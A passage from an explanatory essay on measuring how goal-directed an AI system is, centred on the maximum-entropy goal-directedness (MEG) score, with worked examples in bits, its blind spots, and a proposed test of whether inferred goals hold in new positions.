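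Their method considers many possible goals, gives simpler ones more weight, and allows the agent to make occasional random moves. Langosco and colleagues' test of paths through a grid has the same form.

Suppose a player faces 20 choices between a winning and a losing move and picks the winning one 18 times. An agent that aims to win and picks the winning move 90% of the time would produce this exact record with probability 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015. A device that chooses at random would produce it with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The record therefore multiplies the odds that the player is such an agent rather than a random device by about 1,570.

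Suppose that every position offered one capture, the player always took it, and the capture won in 18 of the 20. The device "always capture" predicts the whole record with certainty. The record favors this device over the agent description by about 670 to one, before accounting for how plausible each was at the start. The result of the comparison therefore depends heavily on which devices it includes.

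*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, and proposes a measure that also takes account of a system's internal workings. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that the method has trouble in simple settings with few possible behaviours, and instead defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. AlphaZero's search fits this definition wherever it can see the result. The policy network fits it only if the training process counts as part of the system.

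There may be no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) says that the formal conditions for treating a system as though it updates its beliefs rationally are fairly weak. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) says that there are usually many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle. Measuring the degree to which a system is an agent avoids the need for a boundary.

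### Measuring a goal in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better "it maximises U" predicts a system's choices than chance does. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a U, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
2. Predict that the system picks move a in position s with probability π(a | s) = e^(β · Q(s,a)) / Σ e^(β · Q(s,b)). The sum runs over all the legal moves b, and Q is the expected U after a move.
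3. Find the β that gives the best predictions, and compare them with random guessing.

β describes how reliably the system picks the better move. At zero, the formula predicts random play, and as β grows it predicts perfect play. Of all the players who do equally well on U, the formula describes the one who is otherwise most random, so it assumes nothing else about the player. In a game with many moves, the method calculates Q backwards from the end, because the value of a move depends on how the player will continue.

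With n options, the score per choice is the average of

log₂ π(chosen move) − log₂(1/n)

Consider a player who faces a series of two-way choices and picks the winning move in nine out of ten. The best β is about 1.1, which makes the formula predict the winning move with probability 0.9. The score is then

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

A perfect player scores 1 bit and a random one scores 0. Predicting the winning move with 99% confidence would reduce the score to 0.32 bits, because the player's occasional mistakes would count heavily against the prediction. Over 20 choices, 0.53 bits per choice adds up to about 10.6 bits, which is equivalent to the factor of roughly 1,570 (2^10.6) in favour of the agent over a random device.

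The score also depends on how hard it is to succeed by chance. The table shows the score for a player who has 30 legal moves and always picks a winning one.

| Winning moves among the 30 | Bits per choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.91 |
| 15 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 0.05 |

Flawless play in an easily won position is therefore almost no evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid world with a cliff. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell, even though the policy was always optimal. The score stayed higher when the method searched for the best-fitting U. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so it looked as if only those squares were its goal.

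### What the score leaves out

A lookup table of the nine-in-ten player's choices would produce the same behaviour, so it would also score 0.53 bits. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, so the score doesn't show whether the system searched, used an intuition or read off a stored answer.

The score doesn't show whether the player is trying to win or lose either. A player who picks the losing move nine times out of ten also gets 0.53 bits, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues say that making the score negative for worse-than-random play would fix this.

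It's harder to separate a goal from the steps that lead to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect one thing only through another, the system scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate thing as for pursuing the final one. In chess, moves affect the recorded reward only through the final position, so AlphaZero will always score at least as high for pursuing certain final positions as for pursuing the reward. This is another reason ordinary games can't show whether it pursues reward for its own sake.

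The score also depends on what the experimenter includes in U. If U can depend on the system's own moves, any fixed rule gets the maximum score, which is Shah's objection again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the moves out of U. But if U leaves out what the system is aiming at, the score can be misleadingly low. For example, a Go program trained for points might look less goal-directed than it is if the experimenter measures only wins.

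Applying the measure to chess would also require approximations, because nobody can calculate Q exactly for most chess positions. Experimenters would have to use a strong engine's evaluations, which contain errors. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only on small problems and say that larger ones may be intractable. They hope to extend MEG by defining U over a network's internal activations.

### The same players in new positions

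MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while a false one may fit the original conditions only by chance. They leave testing this to future work. One could test it by estimating β from familiar positions and then keeping it fixed for unfamiliar ones. The forecaster would still predict the winning move with 90% confidence. The table shows the results this would give for three players who all scored 0.53 bits on the familiar positions.

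| Player | Winning choices in new positions | Bits per choice, with β fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the moves as well as before | 90% | 0.53 |
| Uses a lookup table and guesses when there is no entry | 50% | −0.74 |
| Follows an old rule that now usually loses | 10% | −2.00 |

A negative score means "it wants to win" now predicts worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues' formula would fit a new β to the new positions, which would hide the failure. With that formula, the guesser would score 0, and the player with the old rule would get 0.53 bits again, this time for consistently losing.

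A high score in new positions wouldn't prove that the player searches, because a network that generalised well in a single forward pass could also get one. On Dennett's view, attributing a goal to that network would be as justified as attributing one to a program that plans.

A low score could mean the player has an outdated aim or that it misjudges unfamiliar positions. To separate these explanations, experimenters could change the aim of the game and score a second description, "it wants what used to count as a win", on the same choices. They would need positions where some moves are good under the old aim, some are good under the new one, and some are bad under both. If the old aim predicts the choices well, the player is still acting as it did before the change. If neither aim does, it has probably lost its ability to judge the positions.
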